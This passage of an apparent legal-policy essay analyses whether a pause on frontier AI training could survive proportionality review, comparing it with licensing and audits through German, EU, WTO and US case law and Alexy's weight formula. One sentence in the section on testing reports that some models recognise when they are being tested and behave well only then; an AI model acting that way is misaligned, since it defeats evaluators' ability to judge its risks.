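Licensing affects small companies more because an application costs about the same whatever the applicant's size. Under the same rough assumptions about chips as before, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 2 × 10²⁶ costs about $280 million. A $3 million licence application would add more than 20 per cent to the cost of the smaller project and about 1 per cent to that of the larger one. Open-weight developers, whatever their size, could not meet any licence condition that required them to monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous model.

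Deployment restrictions burden users most, such as a small security firm not on the list of approved customers. The developer loses sales but keeps the model and can continue improving it.

Developers pay for audits first, but they may pass the cost on to users. Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, imagines a country that bans a chemical used to cure beef. Foreign producers absorb part of the cost of complying, because they would lose customers if they raised prices enough to cover all of it. An AI developer with many competitors would probably have to absorb part of the cost too, while one with few could raise its prices. A court will rarely know how much of the cost users end up paying.

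The invented scores below run from 0 (no burden) to 10 (ruinous). In this example, all four measures protect the public equally well, so only their burdens need to be compared.

| Measure | Large laboratories | Entrants | Users | Total | Worst-hit group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Deployment restrictions | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Licensing | 5 | 7 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Pause | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 9 |

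Audits burden no one more than the pause does, so they are less restrictive under any sensible rule. Licensing is lighter than the pause for laboratories and users but much heavier for entrants. Deployment restrictions are lighter than the pause for laboratories but heavier for users and entrants. Whether licensing or deployment restrictions count as less restrictive than the pause therefore depends on how the court treats those who would be worse off under them.

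### Rules for ranking

#### Count only the party that sues

Counting only the burden on the regulated party that has come to court would give absurd results here, though it seems natural in a case about individual rights. A large laboratory could defeat the pause by pointing to licensing, which burdens laboratories less (5 against 9). If parliament then adopted licensing, an entrant could defeat it by pointing to the pause, which burdens entrants less (1 against 7). Each measure would make the other unnecessary, so parliament could lawfully adopt neither.

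The rule also rewards companies for proposing alternatives that hurt their competitors. Sykes notes that a formally neutral regulation can protect domestic firms if they can comply more cheaply than foreign ones. Large laboratories have a similar advantage over start-ups under licensing, because they already employ the lawyers and safety staff who would prepare the application. A laboratory that proposes licensing as the milder measure may be sincere, but a court should consider how much of the burden would fall on its competitors.

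#### Make nobody else worse off

The German rule that an alternative must not burden anyone else more avoids this contradiction. In the pandemic case, some complainants wanted parliament to regulate workplaces more strictly instead of limiting private meetings. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that this was not a less intrusive measure because it would have shifted the burden to third parties.

In the example, a laboratory that challenged the pause in Germany could cite audits as a less restrictive alternative, but not licensing or deployment restrictions, because both burden entrants more than the pause does. An entrant that challenged licensing could not cite the pause, because it burdens laboratories more. So if audits were unavailable, either measure would pass, and parliament could still choose between them.

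The advantage of the German rule is that judges don't have to decide how much harm to a start-up equals how much harm to a large company. But taken literally, it means an alternative doesn't count as milder if it burdens anyone even slightly more. If audits scored 2 for entrants instead of 1, they would no longer count as milder than the pause, even though they would spare laboratories seven points and users four. A court should be able to ignore an extra burden that small. It would have to judge what counts as small, but that is far easier than comparing 7 with 9.

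A developer can also redesign its alternative so that no group is worse off. It might propose licensing with free applications for small companies, help with the required tests, and a fee on large laboratories to pay for both. If that changed the scores from 5, 7 and 3 to 6, 1 and 3, licensing would burden laboratories and users less than the pause would, and entrants no more. The subsidy would not solve the problem for open-weight developers, who would need different licence conditions. Any exemption would also have to protect the public equally well, which is doubtful if a small company can build an equally dangerous model.

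#### Add everything up

The scores add up to 14 for the pause and 15 for licensing, which makes the pause slightly less restrictive. But this ranking depends on a one-point difference, and nobody could measure these burdens that precisely.

A bigger difficulty is that the court must decide whether to count each group once or count every member. The table gives each group one score, whatever its size. Suppose instead that each score applies to every member of the group, and that there are 5 laboratories, 50 entrants and a million users. Licensing then totals about 3 million points and the pause about 4 million, almost all of them from users, so licensing becomes the lighter measure. The laboratories' objection to the pause hardly affects the result, although they are the only ones the law forbids to do anything.

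#### Protect the worst-hit

A court could instead compare the heaviest burden that each measure places on any group. Licensing, at 7, would then be less restrictive than the pause, at 9. This rule makes sense if some burdens are so severe that no number of small inconveniences can equal them. On this view, bankrupting a start-up could be worse than making a million people wait a few months for a better chatbot.

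But which party is "worst-hit" depends on whether losses are measured in absolute terms or relative to company size. A large laboratory may lose billions during a pause and survive on its other products, while a much smaller loss could put a new entrant out of business. If a court adjusted for company size, as Mougan and colleagues suggest for evaluations, and this lowered the laboratories' score under the pause from 9 to 6, the pause would become less restrictive than licensing.

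German judges give some weight to how concentrated a burden is, though at the balancing stage. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that the pandemic restrictions made one another harder to bear, but noted that parliament had spread them across many areas of life to avoid overburdening any one group. A pause that stops only five companies would not have this point in its favour.

#### Weigh the rights affected

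The last rule gives more weight to a burden on a stronger right. A court might double the entrants' scores because many entrants are university groups with a claim to freedom of research. Licensing would then total 22 and the pause 15. Licensing, deployment restrictions and the pause would all total 18 if the court instead doubled the users' scores out of concern for their access to information.

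Judges treat some rights as more important than others, so weighting burdens before adding them is closer to real judgments than plain addition. But constitutions don't set numerical weights, such as counting research twice as much as business. The weights are less useful for calculating a total than for explaining why a serious burden on research needs a better reason than an equally serious burden on business.

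The German rule seems the best of these for the necessity stage, with some tolerance for trivial burdens on others. It rules out measures that are plainly more burdensome than necessary. When each remaining option is worse for somebody than the others are, judges have no neutral way to call one less restrictive, so they should assess the chosen measure at the balancing stage.

### Counting only trade

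WTO law mostly avoids comparing burdens on different people by comparing how much each measure restricts trade. Voon (2015) explains that import bans restrict trade directly. If a measure contains no explicit barrier to imports, a panel will probably look at how much it worsens the competitive opportunities of imported products compared with domestic ones.

Suppose a country with many start-ups but no large laboratories pauses sales of all new foreign models, and the foreign laboratories' home government proposes licensing instead. Licensing would restrict trade less, and the extra burden on the country's own start-ups would not count against it. If the large laboratories were domestic and the start-ups foreign, the pause could be the less trade-restrictive measure.

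Trade agreements focus on the burdens a law places on foreigners. Sykes points out that governments tend to ignore these costs because foreigners have no vote. Domestic start-ups need this protection less because they can complain to their own parliament.

A single metric for burden makes ranking easier but can hide most of what matters. Chad Bown and Joel Trachtman, who analysed the Brazilian tyre dispute in 2009, list four things that a full comparison would include: the value of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, the cost of regulation, and the cost to trading partners. The least-trade-restrictive test holds the goal and the contribution fixed and checks whether another measure would restrict trade less at a reasonable cost.

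### Duration and reversibility

The table does not show how long each measure lasts. Suppose the scores are burdens per year. A one-year pause would impose a total burden of 9 points on laboratories. Licensing, at 5 points a year, would exceed that total after 22 months and reach 50 points over ten years. But if the government plans to introduce licensing when the pause ends, laboratories would bear both burdens, and the proper comparison is between licensing now and a pause followed by licensing.

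Simple multiplication also ignores the difference between a delay and a permanent loss. In the pandemic case, the Bundesverfassungsgericht said that a restriction is in principle less severe the shorter it lasts, but that people could never recover the meetings they had missed. A postponed training run can usually take place later, but a new company that runs out of money eight months into a twelve-month pause gains nothing when the pause ends, and a patient may die before a delayed medicine arrives.

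The court also held that parliament could not consider the limits on meetings on their own, because the German states had already imposed similar limits and other restrictions applied at the same time. A developer that had waited a year for a licence before a pause began could likewise ask the court to count the wait as well as the pause.

Lawmakers can often make a measure more reversible without making it much less effective. An order to delete a model destroys the developer's investment even if the model later proves safe. The state could instead keep the weights in sealed storage that neither it nor the developer can open alone. Deletion protects the public better against theft, so a court would have to decide whether sealed storage was close enough to deletion in effectiveness.

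### Access to models and data

The score of only 2 for audits' burden on laboratories depends on auditors keeping what they learn confidential. If an audit includes the model's weights or training methods, these could be stolen, and the developer could not make them secret again. For a company whose main asset is one model, a careless auditor could do more damage than a six-month pause.

Audits could also burden users, for example if auditors read their conversations to check whether people misuse a model. If that raised the users' score from 0 to 5, audits would burden users more than the pause would, and German law would no longer treat audits as a milder alternative. The developer would then have to propose an audit that didn't use the conversations, or one that removed everything in them that could identify users. A court needs to know what auditors may see before it can assess the burden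 of an audit.

### The cost of running a lighter scheme

A pause is fairly cheap to enforce, because few companies own enough chips to break it. Licensing and audits need people who can judge whether a model is safe. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin mainly with broad safety principles, because the risks change quickly and regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. They acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules, and they want regulators to build capacity urgently. A developer would probably prefer this flexible approach to a pause, but it is expensive for the state.

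If taxpayers count as third parties, as they can in Germany, almost any scheme that needs inspectors could be rejected as a less restrictive alternative because taxpayers would have to fund it. The developer's best answer is to offer to pay. Two hundred inspectors at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million for each of five large laboratories, which is little compared with the cost of stopping their largest training runs. Basing the fees on the amount of computation used would spare new entrants most of the cost. The state could then no longer object to the expense, although finding experienced inspectors would still take time.

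WTO judges have been less sympathetic to governments that want to save on enforcement. Korea made shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, so that they could not pass off cheaper foreign meat as Korean. In *Korea – Beef* (2000), the Appellate Body held that Korea could have relied on inspections, records and fines, as it did against similar frauds. Requiring separate shops had shifted the cost of enforcement from the government to sellers of imported beef. A government that paused training because it did not want to pay for inspectors would be shifting that cost to developers in much the same way.

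Bown and Trachtman found the Appellate Body more lenient in the tyre case, where it rejected alternatives on some indication that they were costly, without comparing the costs with the benefits. If a court did the same for AI, a legislature could choose a development pause over licensing by showing that licensing needed a large budget, even if the pause cost the country far more.

### Does necessity become cost-benefit analysis?

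Sykes (2003), in *The Least Restrictive Means*, argued that this kind of review turns into cost-benefit analysis in practice. The comparison of licensing with a pause gives his claim considerable support. A judge who calls the pause less restrictive because its burdens total 14 rather than 15 has compared burdens across society, whatever the judge calls it. A judge who rejects licensing because it would be too expensive to run has done the same.

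*The meaning of ‘necessary’ in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* (2007) disputes this for WTO law. It argues that the Appellate Body has stated a balancing test but never applied it, and that such a test conflicts with each country's right to choose its own level of protection. If a country may decide to tolerate no risk from a product, judges cannot tell it to accept some risk because the trade is valuable. Bown and Trachtman also found no opinion in which the Appellate Body documented a real weighing of costs and benefits, though they regard this as a failing.

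The objection is sound about benefits, because a country that has chosen its level of protection does not have to justify that choice in monetary terms. But licensing and a pause might both reach that level, and the court would still have to decide which was less restrictive. The WTO can decide this by comparing their effects on trade. A court that protects the rights of laboratories, entrants and users has no such single measure, so Sykes's argument is stronger there than in trade law, the subject of the 2007 article's reply.

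A defender of rights could answer that a court may not weigh every burden against every other. In *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), the United States Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising alcohol prices, partly because the state could have reduced drinking through taxes, minimum prices or limits on how much each person could buy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests* points out that these alternatives also burden people. Taxes and minimum prices burden the poor most, and the state would have to track what people buy to enforce a purchase limit. The post allows that the Court's reasoning may still be right if burdens on speech are categorically worse than the others. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not treat them as categorically worse, so it would permit the ban if the alternatives did enough harm elsewhere.

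The same reasoning could exclude some AI measures from the comparison. A court could refuse to treat the storage of every user's questions as a milder alternative to a pause, however much money it saved the laboratories. It could also refuse to let a laboratory's commercial savings outweigh the end of a university's research. Rights help much less when a pause stops one company from training its next model and licensing keeps another from training its first, because both companies rely on the same freedom to conduct a business.

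## How should doubt about audits and licensing be counted?

At the necessity stage, a court has to compare the protection each measure offers as well as the burden it imposes, and with advanced AI it would have little evidence to use. No government has paused frontier training, and licensing meant to prevent AI catastrophes has hardly any record either. The legislature can object that nobody has shown that licensing works, and the developer can make the same objection to a pause.

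The outcome may then depend on which doubts the court counts. If it holds every doubt about licensing against the developer but assumes that the pause would work, no developer could show that a pause was unnecessary.

### How well tests detect danger

A licensing authority has to find out what a model can do, or it may approve a dangerous one by mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict its risks in use. An authority should therefore expect to license some dangerous models. The warning does not establish how many, and imperfect tests may still catch most dangerous models. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave well in a test but not after release.

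Researchers have found many errors in benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole test. In June, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42 per cent of them.

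Errors like these can hide an ability, so a dangerous model would look harmless if a test of hacking skill rejected attacks that work. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the programming problems during training, which makes a model look more capable than it is and could lead an authority to refuse a safe one. Both benchmarks measure general ability, so their error rates are a poor guide to how many dangerous models an authority would miss. Errors can also be corrected once someone looks for them.

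METR's results for a single model in 2026 are more troubling for licensing. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates for this model ran from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the results. If a law required special approval above 8 hours, the model would need approval on any of these estimates. If the limit were 40 hours, whether it needed approval would depend on the scoring method. A long time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can help build a weapon.

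Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, sensibly suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether its action would be justified throughout that range. They write about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the advice suits frontier models just as well.

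A regulator can also keep testing. Mougan and colleagues warn that an evaluation's result can depend on choices such as how the tester draws the sample, and that a test has little value once models get nearly everything right. They argue that the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to testing in stages until the regulator is confident enough in its estimate of the risk. A developer could cite this against a pause, arguing that the remedy for an inconclusive test is a better test of that model rather than a halt for everyone. The argument fails if all the available tests share a weakness, because repeating them would only make the regulator more confident in a wrong answer.

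There is even less evidence about audits. Illinois will not require them until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act's audits are only proposed. Some audits hardly depend on benchmarks. An auditor can check whether staff isolated a group of agents before a dangerous test without knowing exactly how capable the agents were. But auditors judging whether the isolation was good enough need to know what the agents could do, so they face the same difficulty as a licensing authority.

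This evidence gives a court reason to doubt that licensing and some kinds of audit work, but it is not evidence that a pause would work.

### Choosing between two uncertain measures

Suppose a legislature wants to cut the risk of a catastrophe by 80 per cent, and its advisers agree on these invented forecasts.

| | Licensing | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| If it goes well | 60% chance of cutting the risk by 90% | 70% chance of cutting the risk by 95% |
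| If it goes badly | 40% chance of cutting the risk by 40% | 30% chance of cutting the risk by 30% |
| Average cut | 70% | 75.5% |
| Chance of reaching the 80% target | 60% | 70% |
| Worst case | 40% | 30% |

The average for licensing is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, and for the pause it is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 30 = 75.5. The pause does better on average and is more likely to reach the target, but licensing does better in the worst case, perhaps because a pause that went badly would drive the work to countries without inspectors.

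A legislature that trusts its probabilities would normally compare measures by their average cut in risk. If it has promised the public a certain level of protection, the chance of reaching that level may matter more, although this test counts a 79 per cent cut as a failure, just like no cut at all. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, the natural test is the worst case, but used alone it leads to strange choices. It would rank a measure that always cut the risk by exactly 41 per cent above both licensing and the pause, even though that measure could never reach the target.

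People who favour a pause often appeal to the worst case. In this example, licensing has the better worst case. They may be right that the worst case matters most, but they still have to show that a pause would improve it.

Small changes in the forecasts would also reverse the ranking by average. If the chance that licensing goes well were 72 per cent instead of 60, its average would rise to 76, above that of the pause. If the chance that the pause goes well were 61 per cent instead of 70, its average would fall just below 70. Nobody can estimate these chances to within ten percentage points, so a court should be wary of any argument that depends on a difference that small.

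The legal rules from the necessity stage also lead to different results. Under German law, the alternative must clearly work as well as the pause. Licensing does so only if the pause goes badly, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening, so the pause would pass the necessity test.

Under WTO law, the alternative has to reach the chosen level of protection, and the result depends on how sure the court needs to be that it will. If "probably" is enough, licensing qualifies at 60 per cent, and the pause is unnecessary. If the court needs to be 65 per cent sure, only the pause qualifies, at 70 per cent. If it needs to be 75 per cent sure, neither does. If a court required 75 per cent for licensing but accepted the pause at 70, its use of two different standards would decide the case.

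### When two checks miss the same models

A developer will probably propose licensing together with audits. In the earlier example of two checks that each miss 40 per cent of dangerous models, between 16 and 40 per cent get past both, depending on how often the checks fail together. If *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together), the share that gets past both is

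0.4² + *ρ* × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*.

The package can stop at least 80 per cent of dangerous models only if the correlation *ρ* is no higher than about 0.17. At a correlation of 0.5, it would let through 28 per cent. Even a modest tendency for the checks to miss the same models would therefore keep the package from reaching the target. A third check would cut the misses to 6.4 per cent if all three failed independently, but it would add nothing if it relied on the same faulty test as the others.

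The calculation favours the developer if the checks complement each other. For example, a security inspector might tend to catch the cases that a test of the model misses, in which case fewer than 16 per cent of cases would get past both.

A regulator could test this before choosing between licensing and a pause. It could train small models, give some of them a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, and count how many of these got past each check and how many got past both. With 100 such models, the difference between 16 and 40 misses would be easy to see, but the difference between 16 and 22, which would decide whether the package reached the target, could easily be chance. A planted ability may also be easier to find than one that a large model develops on its own. The trial would still provide much better evidence than either party is likely to have now.

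The pause does not avoid this problem if licensing follows it, because the same checks will then miss the same models unless someone improves the checks during the pause.

### What Scotland had to show about alcohol taxes

The Court of Justice considered how much evidence a state needs about an alternative in Case C-333/14, *Scotch Whisky Association* (2015). In 2012, the Scottish Parliament passed a law allowing a minimum price for alcohol, and ministers proposed 50 pence per unit to reduce heavy drinking, particularly of cheap alcohol. A Scottish trade association and two Belgian ones argued that higher taxes would protect health just as well and interfere less with trade between member states.

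The case ended with the UK Supreme Court's *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), which quotes the main passages of the earlier ruling. The Court of Justice held that the state must show that its measure is necessary. The state must support its reasons with appropriate evidence or an analysis, and must also give specific evidence for its arguments. But, as in *Commission v Italy*, it does not have to rule out every conceivable alternative. The national court must examine objectively whether the evidence reasonably supports the state's choice. The court may take into account scientific uncertainty about the measure's effects, and the fact that the minimum price would lapse after six years unless the Scottish Parliament decided to keep it.

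The Court of Justice of the European Union seemed to expect Scotland to lose the case over its minimum price per unit of alcohol. In the headline of its French press release, *La loi écossaise introduisant un prix minimum de vente par unité d'alcool* (2015), the court described the law as contrary to EU law if less restrictive tax measures were possible. All seven judges of the UK Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the Scottish law.

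The judges relied heavily on a study that the University of Sheffield published in April 2016. It estimated that a minimum price of 50 pence would eventually prevent 117 deaths a year among hazardous and harmful drinkers, and that taxes would have to rise by 28 per cent to prevent as many. But the tax would prevent fewer deaths among the heaviest drinkers, particularly those in poverty, who were most at risk. It would also cost the average moderate drinker £17 a year, compared with £2 under the minimum price. Scotland had never wanted to reduce drinking regardless of the consequences, so the judges did not regard the tax as an equally good way to achieve its aim.

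The two measures looked equally effective only if the aim was to prevent a certain number of deaths. In *Protecting Health, or Protecting Trade?*, MacCulloch (2015) had already blamed the problem on an ambiguous aim. The Court of Justice thought that Scotland also wanted to reduce drinking generally, and a general tax serves that purpose well. MacCulloch objected that the Court seemed ready to use proportionality to correct the Scottish Parliament's choice of aim. A legislature regulating AI could face the same problem. Licensing and a pause might prevent the same number of accidents overall, but licensing might prevent far fewer accidents inside laboratories if the authority examined models only before release.

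The associations also complained that Scotland had not worked out the effect on wine producers in other member states, although their own economists had written that the consequences of a minimum price were impossible to determine precisely. The UK Supreme Court thought it unrealistic to expect the government to predict unpredictable effects. By the same reasoning, a legislature can restrict AI without a precise forecast, but it should not then reject licensing because the developer lacks one too.

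A state that offers no real evidence can still lose a proportionality challenge. EU Law Analysis (2016) describes a later case about medicines in which the Court of Justice applied the *Scotch Whisky* test to claims that only certain pharmacies could offer safe supplies and proper advice. The national court had to examine the evidence through "statistical or ad hoc data or by other means", and the need for specific evidence was crucial. A government that merely asserted that audits do not work would have a weak case under this test.

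The date of the evidence also matters. In *Scotch Whisky*, the Court of Justice held that the national court had to consider all the evidence available when it ruled, so Scotland could defend a 2012 law with a 2016 study. The same rule could help a developer challenging a pause. If a trial of licensing caught nearly all the dangerous models while the case was pending, the court would have to consider that result. In Germany, the court looks at what the legislature could know when it passed the law, so the same trial might come too late to count against the original decision, although it would make the pause harder to keep in force.

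Scotland had much better evidence than any legislature regulating AI could produce today. Researchers could study how people had responded to earlier changes in the price of alcohol, and they modelled the minimum price and the tax in the same way. A legislature that wanted to pause AI training could at least follow the method by writing down how it expects licensing to fail, explaining why the pause would not fail in the same way, and publishing its reasoning so that others could challenge it.

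### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to give doubt a definite place in the balancing stage. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) starts from his Law of Balancing, under which the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He grades both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious. The German Federal Constitutional Court treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light burden on producers. Because the health risks of smoking are serious, the warnings were clearly justified. A ban on all tobacco products would be a serious burden and therefore a much harder case.

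He added a second rule about knowledge: the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. The formula combines the two rules. In the version given by Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, it is

*RW* = (*I*₁ × *AW*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *AW*₂ × *R*₂).

The top line describes the right that the measure restricts, and the bottom line describes the aim. *I* is the seriousness of the harm to the right, or the importance of achieving the aim in this case, scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. *AW* is the weight of each principle in the abstract. *R* is the reliability of the assumptions on that side, scored 1, 0.5 or 0.25, which roughly mean certain, plausible and not plainly wrong.

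If *RW*, the relative weight, is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. The measure is justified if *RW* is below 1 and, under the usual definition, also if there is a tie at exactly 1, because a measure fails only if the burden outweighs the gain. Borowski stresses that giving the state the benefit of the doubt is a substantive choice that the structure of the test does not require.

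Suppose a pause seriously and certainly burdens the freedom to conduct a business, so that the top line is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Protecting life from a catastrophe also rates 4 for seriousness, so the result depends on the strength of the evidence that the pause would help and on the abstract weight of life.

| Reliability of the evidence for the pause | Life weighs the same as business freedom | Life weighs twice as much |
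|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/4 = 1 (tie) | 4/8 = 0.5 (pause justified) |
| 0.5 | 4/2 = 2 (pause fails) | 4/4 = 1 (tie) |
| 0.25 | 4/1 = 4 (pause fails) | 4/2 = 2 (pause fails) |

Alexy accepts that the right to life weighs more in the abstract than a general freedom to act. But even if life counts for twice as much as business in this example, a pause still needs evidence that is at least plausible.

The formula is useful because judges have to reveal their assumptions when they apply it. A judge who upholds the pause has to say whether the evidence was good or life was given more weight. But judges still have to choose the grades themselves, and a court could easily count the same doubt twice. If it graded the gain as moderate because the pause might fail, it should not also reduce *R* for that reason.

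The table compares a pause with no restriction at all, but the developer's complaint is that licensing was available. The court should therefore use the formula to compare the extra burden of a pause over licensing with the extra protection it gives. In the forecasts above, the average gain over licensing was only 5.5 percentage points, which might count as moderate or even light.

A more serious weakness is that *R* never falls below 0.25. A one-in-four danger and a one-in-a-million danger could receive the same grade, provided neither claim was plainly wrong. Borowski describes a finer scale that grades the seriousness of a burden or gain in nine steps from 1 to 256. If a court gave a possible catastrophe the top grade but kept 0.25 as the lowest reliability, the catastrophe would count for 64. With equal abstract weights, even very thin evidence of catastrophe would then outweigh a burden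 in any of the six lightest grades and tie with one in the seventh. The Spanish-language article *Una vez más* accepts both of Alexy's rules but considers their mathematical expression in the formula highly open to criticism.

### Necessity or balancing?

Borowski describes necessity as a comparison without weights, so the reliability factors apply only at the balancing stage. On this approach, a court that cannot tell whether licensing works as well as a pause finds that the pause passes the necessity stage, then asks whether evidence this uncertain can justify such a heavy burden.

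In *Scotch Whisky*, the Court of Justice dealt with the uncertainty as part of necessity and did not adopt the separate balancing stage proposed by its Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser. The UK Supreme Court thought this omission was deliberate but saw a difficulty with it, since the tests of suitability and necessity do not cover whether achieving the aim is worth the harm it causes. It suspected that the Court of Justice wanted judges to show restraint because lives were at stake.

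The dispute matters because a small doubt about licensing can eliminate it at the necessity stage but only reduces its weight at the balancing stage. The doubt is therefore better counted at balancing, provided that the court goes on to weigh the pause. If the court is going to stop at necessity, it should ask there how likely each measure is to reach the target, and accept the same degree of confidence for both. Otherwise, uncertainty about licensing would decide the case without the court ever considering uncertainty about the pause.

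### Does irreversible harm justify a double standard?

The case for treating both measures alike begins with doubt about how much a pause would improve safety. A legislature knows that a pause would stop lawful training runs above the threshold, and it can easily mistake this visible effect for the effect on safety. But it does not know how much danger the pause would remove, because some of the work may move abroad and better algorithms may make smaller runs dangerous.

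Mukundan and colleagues argue that a proportionality test should count a benefit that depends on an inference only as far as evidence supports that inference. They had in mind institutions that rely on AI to judge people, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who claims such a benefit. It covers a developer's claim that licensing would catch dangerous models and a legislature's claim that a pause would prevent a catastrophe, since both are inferences.

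Supporters of a pause can reply that the possible mistakes are not equally bad. An unnecessary pause delays useful products, but licensing the wrong model could lead to deaths that no later law can undo. Criminal courts likewise acquit people who are probably guilty because they regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal.

The reply is sound, but it supports less than it seems to, because a pause can also fail. If the extra burden of the pause is 1 and the harm from missing the target is *H*, licensing has an expected harm of 0.4*H*, since the forecasts above give it a 40 per cent chance of missing the target. If the court assumes that the pause always works, the pause's combined burden and expected harm is 1, and it is the better choice whenever *H* is greater than 2.5. If the court accepts that the pause also misses the target 30 per cent of the time, that total rises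 to 1 + 0.3*H*, and the pause is the better choice only when *H* is greater than 10, which is four times the earlier threshold.

A catastrophe could well be more than ten times as bad as the extra burden of a pause, so the legislature may still win. But if the pause had only a 55 per cent chance of reaching the target, it would be more likely to fail than licensing. No value of *H* could then justify it, and a worse catastrophe would strengthen the argument for licensing.

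Irreversible harm therefore justifies weighting the two mistakes differently, but not believing the forecast for the pause more readily than the forecast for licensing.

A better argument for starting with a pause is that the legislature can lift it if licensing turns out to work, but cannot undo a disaster if licensing fails. Keeping that option open gives a pause some extra value, but how much depends on whether anyone uses the time to test the audits and licensing checks. If nobody does, the legislature will know as little at the end of the pause as it did at the beginning, and some of the losses from the pause will be permanent.

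It also matters who could have produced the missing evidence. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, though Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that compliance does not mean zero risk. A similar division of responsibility would make sense here. A frontier developer that refuses to let outsiders test its models should not be able to complain that the legislature has underestimated licensing. Nor should a legislature be able to defend its pause by saying that nobody knows whether licensing works if it has the money and the models for a trial with planted abilities but chooses not to hold one.

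## How far do courts defer to lawmakers' predictions?

A legislature that pauses AI training is predicting that licensing would protect people less well, and a court has to decide how closely to check that prediction. Suppose seven of ten experts testify to a parliamentary committee that licensing with audits would work as well as a pause. The other three disagree and give sensible reasons, and parliament follows the three.

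On the same evidence, the outcome depends on the standard of review. If judges reject only forecasts that are obviously wrong, they will uphold the pause, because three competent people support it. If they ask whether the forecast was reasonable, they will probably still uphold the pause, provided parliament listened to the seven and explained why it disagreed with them. If they weigh the evidence for themselves, they may well side with the seven and find the pause unnecessary.

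### Three intensities of review in Germany

The scale of review in German law comes from the co-determination judgment of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1979). A 1976 law had given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders' side could normally win a tied vote. Nine companies and 29 employers' associations challenged the law. They predicted that it would stop companies from functioning properly, while parliament had predicted that it would not.

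The court held that parliament may pass a law, even a far-reaching one, without being certain of its effects. Courts can still review parliament's forecast, because parliament must be able to show what it based the forecast on. The court then distinguished three intensities of review. The examples below come from the headnotes published by Haufe, a German legal publisher.

| Intensity | What the judges ask | Earlier examples |
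|---|---|---|
| Evident error | Is the forecast obviously wrong? | The 1972 treaty between West and East Germany; road haulage |
| Plausibility | Did parliament assess the available evidence reasonably? | Laws on the flour-milling industry |
| Intensive review | Does the evidence persuade the judges themselves? | Pharmacies (1958); abortion (1975); life imprisonment (1977) |

Three factors in particular determine how strictly the court reviews a forecast by parliament: the nature of the subject, how far parliament could form a reliable judgment, and the importance of the interests at stake. The effects of co-determination depended on whether managers and workers would cooperate and on how the world economy developed, which nobody could know. Life and personal liberty were not at stake. The court therefore did not require parliament to show that its forecast would probably come true. It found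 the forecast plausible, so it did not have to decide whether checking for evident error would have been enough.

For an AI pause, the first two factors favour the legislature, because the technology changes quickly and its effects are hard to predict. The third could favour either side. The legislature would say it is protecting lives, but a developer could cite the pharmacy case. Bavaria also claimed to be protecting health, yet the judges reviewed its forecast intensively because the law kept qualified people out of an occupation. A pause would also keep new companies out of AI development. But the judges in 1958 could learn from places where pharmacists were free to open shops, and nobody has experience of unrestricted superintelligence. Plausibility review therefore seems the most likely standard for a pause in Germany, at least at first.

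### Nuclear power, modified crops and the pandemic

The *Kalkar* decision of 1978 concerned the licensing of a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farmer who lived near the site challenged the licence, and the administrative court hearing his case doubted that the Atomic Energy Act gave officials enough guidance for a decision this important. Germany had no commercial experience with these reactors, and nobody could rule out a serious accident. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took the precautions that current science and technology required.

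The farmer wanted more restriction, so nobody in the case proposed a lighter alternative. The Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the Act. It reasoned that demanding absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licensing of technology. In the court's view, citizens have to live with the risks that remain once the state has done what practical reason requires, and parliament and the government must choose when the facts are uncertain. A parliament could rely on *Kalkar* to defend AI licensing against people who want a pause. It could also cite the court's restraint to defend a pause, but the court did not address how much a state may restrict a technology to avoid a remote danger.

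In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by the state of Saxony-Anhalt to the country's genetic engineering law. The law required a public register of fields with genetically modified crops and made growers liable if their crops contaminated a neighbour's, even if they had been careful. Scientists had not settled the long-term effects of such crops, but the court held that parliament could act without empirical proof of the danger. It added that parliament had a special duty of care because the spread of modified organisms might be hard or impossible to reverse.

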